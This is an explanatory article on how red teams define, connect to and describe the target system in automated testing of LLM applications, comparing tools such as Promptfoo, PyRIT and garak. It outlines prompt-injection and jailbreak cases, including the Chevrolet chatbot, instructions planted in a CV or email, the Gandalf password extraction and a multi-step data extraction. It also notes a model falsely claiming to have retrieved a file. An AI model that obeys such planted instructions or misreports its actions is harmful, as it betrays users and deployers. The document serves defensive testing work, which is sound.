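# Defining the target in automated red teaming of language-model systems

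## What counts as a target

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from the war games of the Prussian army, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, through Cold War simulations to computer security. With a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in reply to text, red teaming means sending inputs meant to make the system misbehave, for example by giving away private data or taking an unapproved action. In automated red teaming, software writes most of those inputs and grades the results. The target is the system that receives the inputs and whose responses or actions the software grades.

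Red teams automate mainly because they need to run so many tests. The same input can produce different outputs between runs, so a single harmless reply proves little. Testers have to repeat each attempt across many kinds of harm and styles of attack. When Microsoft released PyRIT, its open-source red-teaming toolkit, in 2024, it described an exercise on one of its Copilot systems. The team generated several thousand malicious prompts and graded the replies within hours instead of weeks. Microsoft also kept probing manually to find blind spots.

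### The test loop

A run begins with the choice of a weakness to test for. A program then writes probes for it, each a single adversarial input or scripted conversation. Probes that test for the same weakness form a probe family. Promptfoo, another open-source testing tool, calls the program that generates such a family a plugin. Next, a delivery strategy changes how the probe arrives, for instance by translating it, encoding it, setting it inside a role-play or spreading it over several turns. The tool sends the result to the target and records the response, and a grader decides whether the probe succeeded.

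*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of grader: keyword lists, which are easy to control but don't account for meaning; trained classifiers, which often need examples of each kind of harm; and a second language model acting as judge, which takes little effort to set up. The simplest runs end with the grader's verdict. In iterative runs, the attacking model uses the verdict to revise the probe and tries again.

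In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) ran the iterative version against Gandalf, a chatbot that the security company Lakera built as a game. Gandalf is set up to withhold a password, and each of its ten levels adds defences such as stricter instructions, lists of blocked words, and input and output filters. The team gave an attacking model, GPT-4o, the written objective of obtaining the password, set Gandalf as the target, and wrote graders that checked the replies for a password. The attacking model kept a log of the exchange and adapted each new message to it, while Gandalf had no memory of earlier messages. The attack extracted the passwords of the first four levels. Because the levels differ in the defences around the model, each one is a different target, whether or not the underlying model stays the same.

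The usual summary of a run is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that the grader counts as successful. These two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester pursues 10 goals with 5 attempts each, and the grader counts 6 successes spread over 4 of the goals. The ASR is then 12% by attempt (6/50) and 40% by goal (4/10). Neither figure means much unless the reader knows which target was tested.

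### Four kinds of target

Suppose a company builds an assistant for its staff. In the first version, employees' questions go straight to a foundation model (a general-purpose model with no application around it) that the company rents from a provider. The model can answer general questions about employment law but has no information about this employer.

For the second version, the company adds its staff handbook, leave rules, and files on individual employees. Before the model answers a question, software searches these documents and adds the matching passages to the model's input. This makes the assistant a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system. For the third version, the company adds tools, which are functions the model can call to look up a leave balance and book leave. The assistant is now an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions over several steps. The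 fourth version is on a web page that requires a login. The target can be the complete web application, including the user accounts, the page that displays the replies, and the ordinary code in between.

Each version adds ways to fail. The bare model can give a wrong or offensive answer. The RAG system can also show one employee another's file, the agent can book leave in the wrong person's name, and the web application can attribute a request to the wrong user.

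There are also more entry points, or channels through which an attacker's text can reach the model. This matters most for prompt injection, which MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes as slipping a model instructions to do things its developers or users do not want. In direct prompt injection, a user writes a message meant to override the system's instructions. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming* recounts how a user gave a Chevrolet dealer's customer-service chatbot a new objective and got it to agree to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for one dollar. Promptfoo classifies the case as jailbreaking, its term for attacks on the safety rules built into the model. Direct prompt injection describes it better, because the user overrode the dealer's instructions. The same reply from a bare model would not have embarrassed anyone, because a bare model does not sell cars for a dealer.

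In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content that the system reads, such as a document or a web page. A job applicant could plant a sentence in a CV that the company later files with its personnel documents. When a manager asks the assistant about the applicant, the software retrieves the CV, and the planted sentence enters the model's input along with the manager's question. Purpura and colleagues describe the same attack through public knowledge bases such as Wikipedia. The first version of the staff assistant reads only what employees type, so this attack cannot reach it.

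### How the tools define a target

Promptfoo's *Running Red Teams* defines targets by listing them: a web application, an agent, a foundation model "or any other LLM entity". Palo Alto Networks' *Targets*, the guide to a commercial product, defines the target as the endpoint under assessment, which can be a model, an application or an agent. RAG systems appear on neither list, but Promptfoo covers them with an extra setting for targets that reach external systems.

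Other tools define the target by how they connect to it. Dreadnode's *Targets* defines it as the system under test, which is whatever accepts the attack's prompt and returns a response. *Key Concepts and Classes*, from the documentation of garak, an open-source scanner now under NVIDIA, calls the equivalent component a "generator". A generator wraps an LLM or dialogue system, takes a prompt and returns the output, and hides everything else. The command-line option that selects a generator in garak is called target_type, so the two words refer to the same part.

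PyRIT uses the term "target" most loosely. Microsoft introduced PyRIT's targets as generative AI systems, either offered as a web service or embedded in an application. Lopez Munoz and colleagues explain that in the toolkit, the same component also connects to the models that help write attacks or score replies, and that it can send an email or add text to a website that some model may read. PyRIT's *Azure Blob Storage Targets* calls a target "anything that you send prompts to" and describes one that uploads the prompt as a text file to a storage container. The container returns no response to grade. It is an entry point, and the target in the usual sense is the assistant that later opens the file.

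The main parts of the loop line up as follows.

| Part of the loop | Promptfoo | PyRIT | garak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of probes | Plugins | Datasets of prompts and templates | Probes |
| Delivery strategy | Strategies | Converters and orchestrators | Buffs |
| Target | Target | Target | Generator |
| Grader | Fixed rules or a grading model | Scorers | Detectors |

None of these definitions specifies where a target ends. The finished staff assistant is a web application containing an agent, which contains a retriever that feeds a model, so a tester could accurately choose any label on Promptfoo's list. The connection does not determine the boundary either. A garak scan covers the model if the tester connects it to the provider's model, or whatever is behind the company's own chat address if the tester connects it there. The output is text in both cases.

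The key decision is therefore where to draw the target boundary, which separates the components under test from those that the tester leaves out, replaces or assumes to be safe. Suppose the company tests the third version of its assistant with a dummy booking system that accepts every request. The test can show whether an attacker can get the model to request leave in a colleague's name, but not whether the real booking system would refuse the request. "We tested the agent" would describe both this test and one with the real system attached, though their results could be very different.

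Promptfoo recommends testing end to end, in an environment close to production, with tools and filters in place. A wider boundary makes a failure harder to locate, especially in black-box testing, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. White-box testing, with access to the model's weights, allows stronger attack algorithms, but Promptfoo notes that these tend to be slow and tied to one model, and that most developers build on models whose weights they cannot see.

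### Model-layer and application-layer threats

Promptfoo sorts threats into two layers, which gives a tester one way to decide how wide the boundary should be. Model-layer threats are present in the model by itself. They include prompt injections and jailbreaks, hateful or biased text, invented facts, copyright violations, unsuitable medical or financial advice, and personal data left over from training. Application-layer threats appear only once a developer connects the model to something else:

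- indirect prompt injection;
- leaks of personal data from the model's context, such as retrieved documents;
- misuse of tools to reach data or privileges that the user should not have;
- off-topic use of the product, which Promptfoo labels hijacking;
- data leaving through the interface, for example by way of an image link in a reply.

Promptfoo favours the second layer. It argues that most applications use an existing model, so the threats likely to do the most technical damage come with the application. It adds that most teams it talks to get more out of fixing technical security flaws, because problems in foundation models are shrinking as research advances and tend to have smaller effects.

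This is good advice for the company with the staff assistant, because the company cannot retrain a rented model but can change which files the retriever may open. The argument is weaker as a general ranking of risks. It is based on the experience of a vendor whose customers build applications, it includes no figures, and a laboratory about to release a model has the opposite priorities.

The layers also overlap, as Promptfoo acknowledges. Leaks of personal data appear on both lists. Excessive agency, in which a system does more than it should, is on the model list, although a model without tools has few ways to act. In 2023, Discord introduced Clyde, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Users framed forbidden requests as role-play and, according to Promptfoo, got past both OpenAI's safety training and Clyde's own content filters.

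A threat at one layer is sometimes repaired at the other. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, learned by attacking other models in simulated web browsing, email and code editing, mostly through prompt injection, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 against it and claims that GPT-5.6 is its most robust release. Promptfoo lists instructions planted in a web page as an application-layer threat, but OpenAI worked on them by changing the model. A company that wants to know which layer let an attack through can send the same probes to both the bare model and the whole application.

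### Who owns Promptfoo

The owner of a testing tool matters when the tool compares competing models. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into OpenAI Frontier, a platform where businesses create and run agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were not public. The deal appears to have closed, because the project's code repository now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

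The same repository advertises side-by-side comparison of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so one of the companies being compared now owns the comparison tool. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promise to keep the tool open source and to continue supporting a diverse range of providers. The open licence partly supports that promise, since anyone can inspect the published code or continue developing it separately. But according to Promptfoo's guide to its enterprise edition, customers must connect to Promptfoo's own domain before they can generate a red team, and the licence for the published code does not give them access to the code that runs there.

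This conflict of interest is a reason to repeat any ranking of rival models with a second tool, though it is not evidence that the first favours OpenAI's models. PyRIT and garak come from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which also have commercial interests in AI. The conflict matters much less to a company that compares its staff assistant before and after a repair, because the same probes and grader apply to both versions.

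### Who draws the boundary

Majumdar and colleagues would define the target much more broadly. They argue that AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects how those models behave inside applications, among users and in organisations. They keep model testing as a "micro" level and add a "macro" level that follows the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. A third, "meta" level covers risks from interactions between technical parts, organisations and surroundings.

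At inception, a red team in their sense would ask whether the company needs AI to answer questions about leave at all. At the data stage it would ask who may read the files on individual employees, and at retirement what happens to the stored conversations. Probes can't address these questions, because at inception there is nothing yet to probe. The argument is mostly about the limits of automated red teaming, not the definition of a target. It does bear on the target's boundary in one respect, because some failures arise only when components interact, and testing each component separately will miss them. The argument is conceptual, based on systems theory and cybersecurity practice, and includes no comparison of narrow and wide tests. The paper also acknowledges that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI.

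For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, and found that red teamers in industry rarely decide the scope of their tests alone. They often negotiate their plans with developers and clients, especially when an outside firm does the testing, and the organisation's priorities narrow the scope. One interviewee at a social media company worked from a list of keywords divided among four colleagues and did not discuss anything outside it. Another, testing weather-prediction software for a client, broke into the back end with colleagues and paused the sensors that supplied data to the AI system before the leadership ordered them to stop.

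Timing adds to the pressure. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming came in after the software was built, and four put it just before release, when a finding about the basic design means expensive rework. The sample is small, the researchers recruited partly through participants' own contacts, and more than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience. Only two worked for independent red-teaming firms, so the evidence on negotiation with clients is weaker still. It shows that such bargaining happens but gives little indication of how often. If the supplier of the company's leave-booking system refuses to let testers touch it, that system falls outside the boundary for reasons unrelated to risk, and readers of the resulting ASR need to know that it was excluded.

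## Connecting to a target and describing it

After a red team draws the boundary, it writes the target definition, the record a testing tool needs before it can send a probe. The record covers how to reach the target, what it is for, who uses it and what it may do. Promptfoo's enterprise edition divides the record into two parts. "General Settings" holds the technical details for reaching the target and reading its responses. "Context" holds the target's objective, its rules and the kind of user the red team should impersonate. A mistake in either part can change the ASR even if the target hasn't changed.

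### The target as a function

It is useful to think of the target as a function, T, which takes four arguments and returns two results:

`(output, new state) = T(input, state, user, configuration)`

| Term | Meaning for the staff assistant | Field that fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whatever the attacker controls in one request, usually the typed message | Input variables and their places in the request |
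| State | Everything the system has kept from earlier, such as the conversation so far and the leave bookings in the database | Session settings and test data |
| User | The employee on whose behalf the system acts | Login token and user role |
| Configuration | What stays constant during a run: the model, its written instructions, the filters, the tools and the searchable documents | Web address or model name, with a version label |
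| Output | The reply, along with any tool calls that the system reports | Response parser |
| New state | The longer conversation and any new booking | Session identifier for the next turn, and a reset of the test data after each probe |

Because outputs vary between runs, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is only an estimate. It is hard to interpret unless the tester keeps the user, the configuration and the starting state fixed while varying the input.

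Testers can easily lose track of the configuration, because a web address stays the same when the company replaces the model behind it. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes tags that a tester can attach to a run, for example to record the exact version of the company's code. The tester should record the model's version too, because the company's code does not change when the provider updates a rented model. Palo Alto Networks' *REST API or Streaming or WebSocket Connection Method* advises testers who want to compare configurations to set up several targets that differ only in the setting under study.

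Systems also differ in what they do with the user's identity. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a deliberately vulnerable chatbot that can check the weather, fetch company documents and send email, all with made-up data. The application adds a short note to every message giving the user's role and permissions, and relies on the model to enforce them. No code checks whether the user may fetch documents, so an attacker only has to get the model to comply. One Promptfoo probe, written as a message from a new member of the procurement team, got the chatbot to share what it presented as a file of airline contract rates.

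The automated grader passed 93.33% of NVISO's test cases, but a manual check found one more successful attack, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. Those percentages fit 14 and 13 passes out of 15. With so few cases, a single grading error halved the measured attack success rate.

### Following one probe

Suppose a probe asks the assistant for a colleague's salary, and the tool connects over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The tester has given the tool a request template, which is a copy of the request the chat page would send, with a placeholder for the employee's message. The tool replaces the placeholder with the probe and adds a login token, a string of characters that proves which account is making the request. The token determines the user term of the function, regardless of how the rest of the target definition describes the user.

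The request also carries a session identifier, which links the message to a conversation. According to Promptfoo's *Session Management*, the tool can either generate a new identifier for each test case or copy the one the server returns and send it with the next turn.

Multi-turn attacks also depend on where the conversation is stored. Some targets keep the history on the server, so the tool should send only the newest message. Others keep nothing, so the tool has to resend the whole transcript each turn, as Promptfoo does by default. If the tool sends only the newest message to a target that keeps nothing, each turn arrives without its context and the attack can't build up gradually. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Multi-Turn Conversations*, the company's product leaves multi-turn attacks off by default, so a tester who overlooks this setting gets results for single messages only.

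The server's answer usually arrives as structured data, with the reply in one field among several. A response parser extracts the reply. In Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*, the tester writes a short path to the right field. The grader then uses the parser's result and the description of the target to decide whether the assistant passed, so anything the parser leaves out cannot affect the verdict.

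### Ways to connect

A model API, the interface through which a provider sells access to its model, is the easiest target to set up. The tester names the model and supplies an access key, and the tool already supports the format. Promptfoo's *Getting started* suggests this method for teams that have no running application yet. They write the application's instructions into the test and send them to the model with each probe. This tests the model and its instructions, but not the finished product's document search, permission checks or filters.

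An HTTP endpoint is a web address that accepts requests, and a test through it covers whatever the company runs behind that address. Promptfoo's *Connecting to Targets* recommends a single endpoint that takes a user's input and returns a response. Many chatbots instead stream the reply in pieces or have the page check repeatedly for new messages. For these, Promptfoo suggests building an alternative endpoint that returns the whole reply at once. That makes testing easier, but the alternative is different code, so if the live version filters replies as they stream, the tester needs to confirm that the alternative applies the same filter.

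With a custom script, the tool passes the probe to a program the tester has written, which returns the text to grade. The script can log in through several steps, make any number of requests and collect extra evidence, such as a list of tool calls. A bug in the script can affect every result.

A browser connection includes the web page in the test. Promptfoo's *Browser Provider* uses Playwright, a browser-control library, to open the page, type the probe, click a button and extract the text that appears. PyRIT's *Generic Playwright Target* uses the same library to test chatbots and other web interfaces. This method is slow because every probe has to wait for a page, and a redesign can break it. The tester also has to choose which part of the page to read. Promptfoo's sample browser script returns only the first three matching results, so a leak in the fourth would not reach the grader.

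A sensible plan for the staff assistant is to send most probes through the HTTP endpoint and a few through the browser to check what the page does with the replies.

### Targets with several inputs

Many applications take other inputs besides a message. Promptfoo's *Multi-Input Red Teaming* uses the example of FinBot, a practice system from the security organisation OWASP in which an AI assistant approves or flags suppliers' invoices. Each request contains a supplier number and a description of the work. A test that varies only the description can show whether text in that field gets an invoice approved. The test must also vary the supplier number to show whether one supplier can submit an invoice as another, or whether a false number and a misleading description succeed together when each would fail alone.

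To test these combinations, the tester names both fields in the target definition and describes each in a sentence. Promptfoo then generates values for them together. A field can also be a file. Promptfoo can put the attacker's text in the body, a comment, a footnote or a header of a Word document and keep the accompanying question ordinary, as in the case of the planted CV, where the manager who asks about the applicant has done nothing wrong.

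Some probe families do not work with targets that take several inputs. Promptfoo skips these families and logs their names. They include the test for leaks between sessions and several published prompt collections. Two runs with the same list of probe families can therefore cover different weaknesses, so their scores may not be comparable.

A user ID can belong to either the input or the user term, depending on how the system identifies the user. If the staff assistant trusts the ID in the request, an attacker can change it, so the tool should vary it. If the server identifies the user from the login token, the attacker has no such control. A test script that logs in as whichever employee the probe specifies would then give the attacker a power that no real employee has, and that alone would raise the ASR.

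### Connection failures and the ASR

Testers can catch most connection faults with smoke tests, which are quick checks with harmless messages before the real run.

Suppose the login token expires partway through a run. The server returns an error page, the parser passes on its text, and the grader finds no salary in it and records a refusal. If 60 of 200 probes end this way and 21 of the other 140 succeed, the measured attack success rate is 10.5% (21/200) rather than the 15% (21/140) among probes that reached the assistant.

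Promptfoo counts errors separately from passes and fails, but only if the connection reports them as errors. Promptfoo's sample script does this for failed requests. When a reply lacks the expected field, however, the script returns "No response received" as ordinary output, which the grader would then grade. Similarly, the sample parser in Promptfoo's *Handling Multiple Response Types* looks for a field called "response", but the sample reply on the same page puts the text in a field called "message", so a tester who copied both would lose every ordinary answer.

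If a content filter is inside the target boundary, a blocked probe should count as a failed attack. But another sample on the same Promptfoo page labels every response with HTTP status 400 as a filter block, although servers also use that status for badly formed requests. Palo Alto Networks' *Error Signals* gives testers separate signals for a rate limit, a rejected login, a filtered response and a failure of the target. It notes that the product cannot recognise a filtered response by itself when the response has the normal success status, so the tester has to write that check.

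A smoke test for all of this needs three messages. In the first, the tester asks for a fact from the staff handbook and checks the answer. The second uses an invalid token and should show up as an error. The third contains something the filter is certain to block, and should show up as filtered.

#### Sessions that carry over

Promptfoo's multi-turn strategies use each session identifier for only one conversation. But if a tester copies a working request from a browser into the template and leaves its session identifier fixed, every probe becomes part of the same conversation.

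Sharing a session between tests can raise the attack success rate (ASR). Promptfoo's *Cross-Session Leak Plugin* generates pairs of prompts. In one, user A shares something confidential, and in the other, user B tries to extract it. If both prompts arrive in the same session, the grader records a leak even though the assistant only repeated something from the same conversation. A shared session can also lower the ASR, because a model that has just refused several requests may be more likely to refuse the next one.

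To check that test cases don't share memory, the tester gives the assistant a made-up code word in one test case and asks for it in the next. The assistant should not know it. The tester then gives the word in the first turn of a single conversation and asks for it in the second, where the assistant should repeat it, to confirm that the session keeps earlier turns.

#### Missing tool calls

A parser that returns only the reply text omits the agent's actions. If a probe gets the staff assistant to book leave in a colleague's name and the reply is "All done", the grader has no evidence of the booking and will probably record a failed attack, which lowers the ASR.

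The opposite error is also possible, because a model can claim to have done something it never did. In NVISO's test, the grader justified one verdict by citing the model's claim to have retrieved the file of contract rates. The text that followed contained only general booking procedures and no rates, presumably because the tools returned made-up data. A record of tool calls would have shown whether the model had used the document tool.

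As a smoke test, the tester asks for something harmless that requires a tool, such as the test user's own leave balance. The tester then checks that the tool's name appears in the parser's result and that the application's log contains the same call.

#### Conversations that stop early

Servers often limit how many requests an account can send in a given time. If the limit cuts off a ten-turn attack after four turns, it never reaches the later turns, where a gradual attack is most likely to succeed. Counting the truncated conversation as a failed attack lowers the ASR. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* claims that multi-turn approaches "routinely add 70–90% more successful attacks". It gives no data, but even a much smaller effect would make truncation a serious problem.

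Excluding truncated conversations can raise the ASR instead. Attacks that succeed early finish before the limit takes effect, so successes make up too large a share of the remaining conversations.

A tester can check for truncation by running several harmless ten-turn conversations at the planned speed and counting the replies. If some are missing, Promptfoo suggests marking the tool's requests and exempting them from the rate limit. Palo Alto Networks' rate-limit signal instead makes the tool wait and retry. Waiting is usually better when there is time, because the limit also slows down real attackers, and a test without it measures a configuration they would not face.

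### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Testers also need to state how much access they have to the target's internals. Black-box access, limited to inputs and outputs, is enough for most delivery strategies, including ones that revise a probe after each reply, but it often doesn't show whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, or whether a booking really took place. Promptfoo's walkthrough of Prompt Airlines, a practice chatbot from the security company Wiz, begins with reconnaissance because a black-box tester starts with very little information.

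White-box access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, permits gradient-based attacks. In these attacks, a program calculates how small changes to the input would affect the probability of a chosen output, then uses the result to search for text that produces that output. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that basic techniques often work as well as these resource-intensive attacks, and sometimes better, though they base this on their experience at Microsoft rather than on a controlled comparison.

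Grey-box access is anything in between. The tester might have the system's written instructions, source code or logs, but not the weights. The company with the staff assistant has this kind of access. It can check the booking log to confirm an attack, or switch off a filter to see which component blocked a probe, but it can't compute gradients through a rented model.

A detailed target definition gives the attacking model some grey-box knowledge even when the connection is black-box. Promptfoo's example for a healthcare assistant lists the systems the assistant can reach, its security measures and the format of its patient and prescription numbers. The resulting ASR estimates what an informed insider could achieve, and a stranger would probably do worse. An insider is the right attacker to imitate for the staff assistant, because its users are employees who already know much of this information.

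### How the description affects probes and grades

The descriptive half of the target definition covers the target's purpose, its rules, what users may see and do, the connected systems, and the user the red team impersonates. The attacking model uses this information to write suitable probes, and can write only generic ones if the description merely identifies the target as a company chatbot. For example, if the description also includes that the assistant opens personnel files and that HR staff have wider access, the attacking model can write a probe in which an ordinary employee claims to work in HR.

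The grader uses the same description to decide what counts as a failure. A reply that gives Maria's salary is correct if the person asking is Maria or an HR manager with access to pay records, but it is a serious leak if the person is a colleague in another department. The reply is identical in each case, so a grader can't judge it reliably without information about who asked.

Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* illustrates this with a chatbot much like the staff assistant. The good description gives the different access levels of basic, HR and executive users and identifies the current user as a basic employee. It also lists what this employee may see, such as holiday policies, and what is off limits, such as information about other employees. The bad description is one sentence identifying the target as a company chatbot for employees. Promptfoo warns that such a vague description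 leads to false positives, a term it uses for grading errors in either direction.

Promptfoo goes further in its guide to best practices and calls an under-specified description the main cause of false flags. It publishes no figures to support this, but the salary example shows why the problem is likely to be common. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* describes how testers can handle borderline cases by adding written guidance that overrides the standard criteria. In its example, a financial chatbot must be able to describe what a fund invests in, and fails only if it recommends buying or selling.

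When the attacking model and the grader use the same description, an omission affects both. If the company forgets to list salaries as confidential, the attacking model is less likely to try to extract them, and the grader is less likely to flag a response that reveals one. The ASR will then be lower than it should be, so someone who knows the company's access rules should read the description before the run.

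A mismatch between the user role in the target's description and the account used to connect can distort test results. Promptfoo lets a tester define several contexts, each with its own user role and description, and generates separate tests for each one. It passes the role to the tester's script, but the script still has to log in with the matching account. If the description specifies a basic employee but the token belongs to an HR manager, the assistant will correctly show pay records to the HR account, and the grader will count each one as a leak, which raises the ASR. If the description specifies an HR manager but the token belongs to a basic employee, the grader may excuse real leaks, which lowers the ASR. The tester can check which account the tool is using by sending a harmless request for a file that only HR can open.

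### Automated target discovery

When testers do not have a good description, they can try to get one from the target. Promptfoo's *Target Discovery* describes an agent that questions the target repeatedly until it has enough information to write a profile. It looks for answers to four questions:

- What is the target for?
- What are its limitations?
- Which tools can it use?
- Who does it treat as its user?

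The profile records the model's description of the system, which may be wrong. Promptfoo's labels reflect this, such as "The target believes its purpose is". If the staff assistant's instructions forbid it to discuss pay, for example, the model may answer that it has no access to salaries, even though the document search can open the files that contain them. If the tester copies that answer into the target definition, the attacking model may not try to obtain salaries, and the test will miss the most important weakness. A model can also invent tools, or leave out real ones because its instructions tell it to.

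The guide also seems to swap two fields in its advice on where to enter the answers in Promptfoo's cloud edition. It matches the target's limitations with the field for systems that the application can access, and the tools with the field for systems that it should not access. A tester who followed this advice would list the leave-booking tool as forbidden, and the grader could then count ordinary bookings as failures.

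Discovery is most useful for black-box tests, where there may be no other source of information about the target. A company testing its own assistant can compare the profile with its code and documentation. A tool that appears in the profile but not in the documentation is worth investigating, because either the model has made it up or the documentation is out of date.

### Microsoft's ontology

Microsoft's red team describes its attacks with a set of categories that Bullwinkel and colleagues call an ontology. In this ontology, the system is the model or application under test, and the actor is the person the red team imitates. Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance. Techniques are the methods for each stage, and procedures are the exact steps for repeating the attack. The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that results.

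Their example is an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant show a malicious link. The scammer is the actor. The weakness is that language models often struggle to tell a system's instructions from the data they process. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malicious software.

This separates the actor from the user, while a single field for the impersonated user can blur the two. In the function, the scammer supplies the input, but the user is the mailbox owner. If the tester enters the scammer as the impersonated user, the grader may treat every summary as a leak to a criminal. If the tester enters the mailbox owner, the attacking model may write questions the owner would type instead of emails a scammer would send.

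The actor can also be someone with no bad intentions. Microsoft's team played a person in distress in conversations with a chatbot. In another test, it asked an image generator for pictures of people such as secretaries and bosses without specifying their gender, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately. A target definition that only describes attackers would miss these cases.

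The other main addition is impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from possible harms and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause them. For the staff assistant, one such harm is that an employee learns a colleague's salary. The employee might ask directly, claim to be from HR or exploit a conventional software flaw unrelated to the model. Starting from the harm helps testers consider all of these routes, including any missing from a list of probe families.

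It also helps with attacks that need several steps. In one operation, Microsoft's team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of a system's internal functions. The team then planted instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A grader that judged each response separately might have passed the first one, because a function name does little harm by itself.

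The ontology does not cover login tokens, session settings or parsers, so it cannot replace a tool's target definition. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed it over more than 80 operations, but they do not test whether using it helps teams find more problems. They suggest that other red teams adopt the parts they find useful. The actor and the impact are the parts most worth adding to a target definition.

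### A target definition for the staff assistant

A definition for the third version of the assistant, the agent that can look up and book leave, could look like this.

| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The model, its instructions, document search, leave tools and filters, with a test copy of the booking system that has the real permission checks | The copy keeps probes from booking real leave but can still refuse a forbidden request |
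| Configuration | Versions of the code and model, and the date of the document collection | A later run can use the same setup |
| Connection | HTTP request with placeholders for the message and session identifier | The test covers everything behind the chat address |
| User | Token for the test account of an ordinary employee | The server identifies users by token, so probes cannot change the user |
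| State | A new session for each probe, and a reset of leave balances afterwards; within a conversation, the tool sends only the newest message | The server stores the history, and no probe should affect the next |
| Output | Reply text and all tool calls, with errors and filter blocks in separate fields | The grader can check actions as well as words |
| Purpose | Answer questions about company policy and manage the user's own leave | Probes and grades should fit the assistant's job |
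| Permissions | The user may see the handbook, the leave rules and their own file, but not other people's files or salaries, and may not book leave for anyone else | The grader needs to know what counts as a failure |
| Connected systems | Personnel documents, leave balances and leave bookings | The attacking model needs to know what it can try to reach |
| Actor | A curious employee who uses their own account | This person has both the access and a motive |
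| Impact | A colleague's salary becomes known, or a colleague loses leave | These are the harms that the company most wants to prevent |

To test the assistant as an HR manager would use it, the company has to change the token, the permissions and the actor together. To test the planted CV, it makes the CV the input and the job applicant the actor. The user is then the manager, who asks an ordinary question about the applicant, so the run needs the manager's token and permissions.

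## Foundation models as targets

The first version of the staff assistant sent employees' questions straight to a rented foundation model. Even in a target this simple, several components besides the model's weights affect every reply, and a tester who changes one of them is testing a different target under the same name.

### What is under test

| Component | What it does | Open weights run locally | Hosted endpoint |
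|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and precision | The numbers learned in training, which a host may round to save memory | The tester picks the file and the precision | The provider picks both, and the customer sees a name |
| Chat template | Marks where the instructions, the user's message and the reply begin and end | The tester's software applies it | The provider applies it out of sight |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The tester writes it or leaves it empty | The tester writes it, but the provider may add text |
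| Sampling settings | Control how the software picks each next piece of text | The tester sets all of them | The provider may fix some of them |
| Reasoning effort | Controls how much intermediate text the model produces before it answers | The tester sets it if the model supports it | The tester may be able to set it, or gets a default |
| Filters | Block or replace some inputs and outputs | None, unless the tester adds them | Often active, sometimes without notice |

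The chat template is the easiest of these to get wrong. A chat model receives a single string, and only the template's markers separate the developer's instructions from the user's message. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests in that format. A tester who runs open weights with the wrong template may therefore get more harmful replies, or more nonsense, than any real user would.

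Sampling settings can change the ASR even when the model's weights stay the same. The most familiar setting is temperature, T. The software raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model starts its reply to a probe with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10% of the time, and that the start determines whether the rest of the reply refuses or complies. At temperature 0.5 the software squares both probabilities and rescales them, so compliance falls to 0.01/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2%. At temperature 0 it always takes the likelier option, so the model always refuses.

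A tester can't always control these settings on a hosted model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared access routes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 after removing the parameters that the models did not support and leaving reasoning effort at its default.

Whether to test a model with filters depends on which attacker the test should imitate. Anyone can download open weights and run them without a filter, so an unfiltered local test is realistic for an attacker who does this. The staff assistant's users can reach the model only through the provider's filters, so the hosted endpoint is the better target for the company.

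### Weaknesses of a bare model

In the Promptfoo guide *How Much Does Foundation Model Security Matter?*, Sauter argues that every language model has some model-layer weaknesses, however thoroughly its developer tests it. Each weakness needs its own kind of probe.

To test for harmful content, a tester usually starts with a public list of forbidden requests. JailbreakBench, for example, has 100 requests in ten categories of misuse. The tester sends each request plainly and then again with jailbreaks, because a model that refuses the plain request may comply with a disguised one.

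Bias rarely shows in a single answer, so the tester compares answers to questions that differ in the group they mention. Ai2's *24 Risk & Harms Evaluation Resources for Foundation Models* includes one set of such questions, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which covers nine social dimensions relevant to English speakers in the United States. A company in another country would have to add questions about the prejudices that matter there.

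A tester can check for fabrication by asking about a court ruling that does not exist and seeing whether the model describes it. To test recall of training data, the tester supplies the beginning of a text that the developer probably used in training and checks whether the model continues it word for word. The grader needs the original text for comparison, because an invented telephone number looks the same as a leaked one.

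Attacks that need documents, tools or other users' data are impossible until the model is connected to them. If a tester asks the bare model for Maria's salary and it names a figure, the model has almost certainly made the figure up, because it has no access to the personnel files. A grader that records this as a data leak has misclassified a fabrication.

Microsoft (2025) makes a similar division in the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Developers can supplement the existing categories of model risk with agentic risks, such as prohibited actions and failures to keep to the assigned task.

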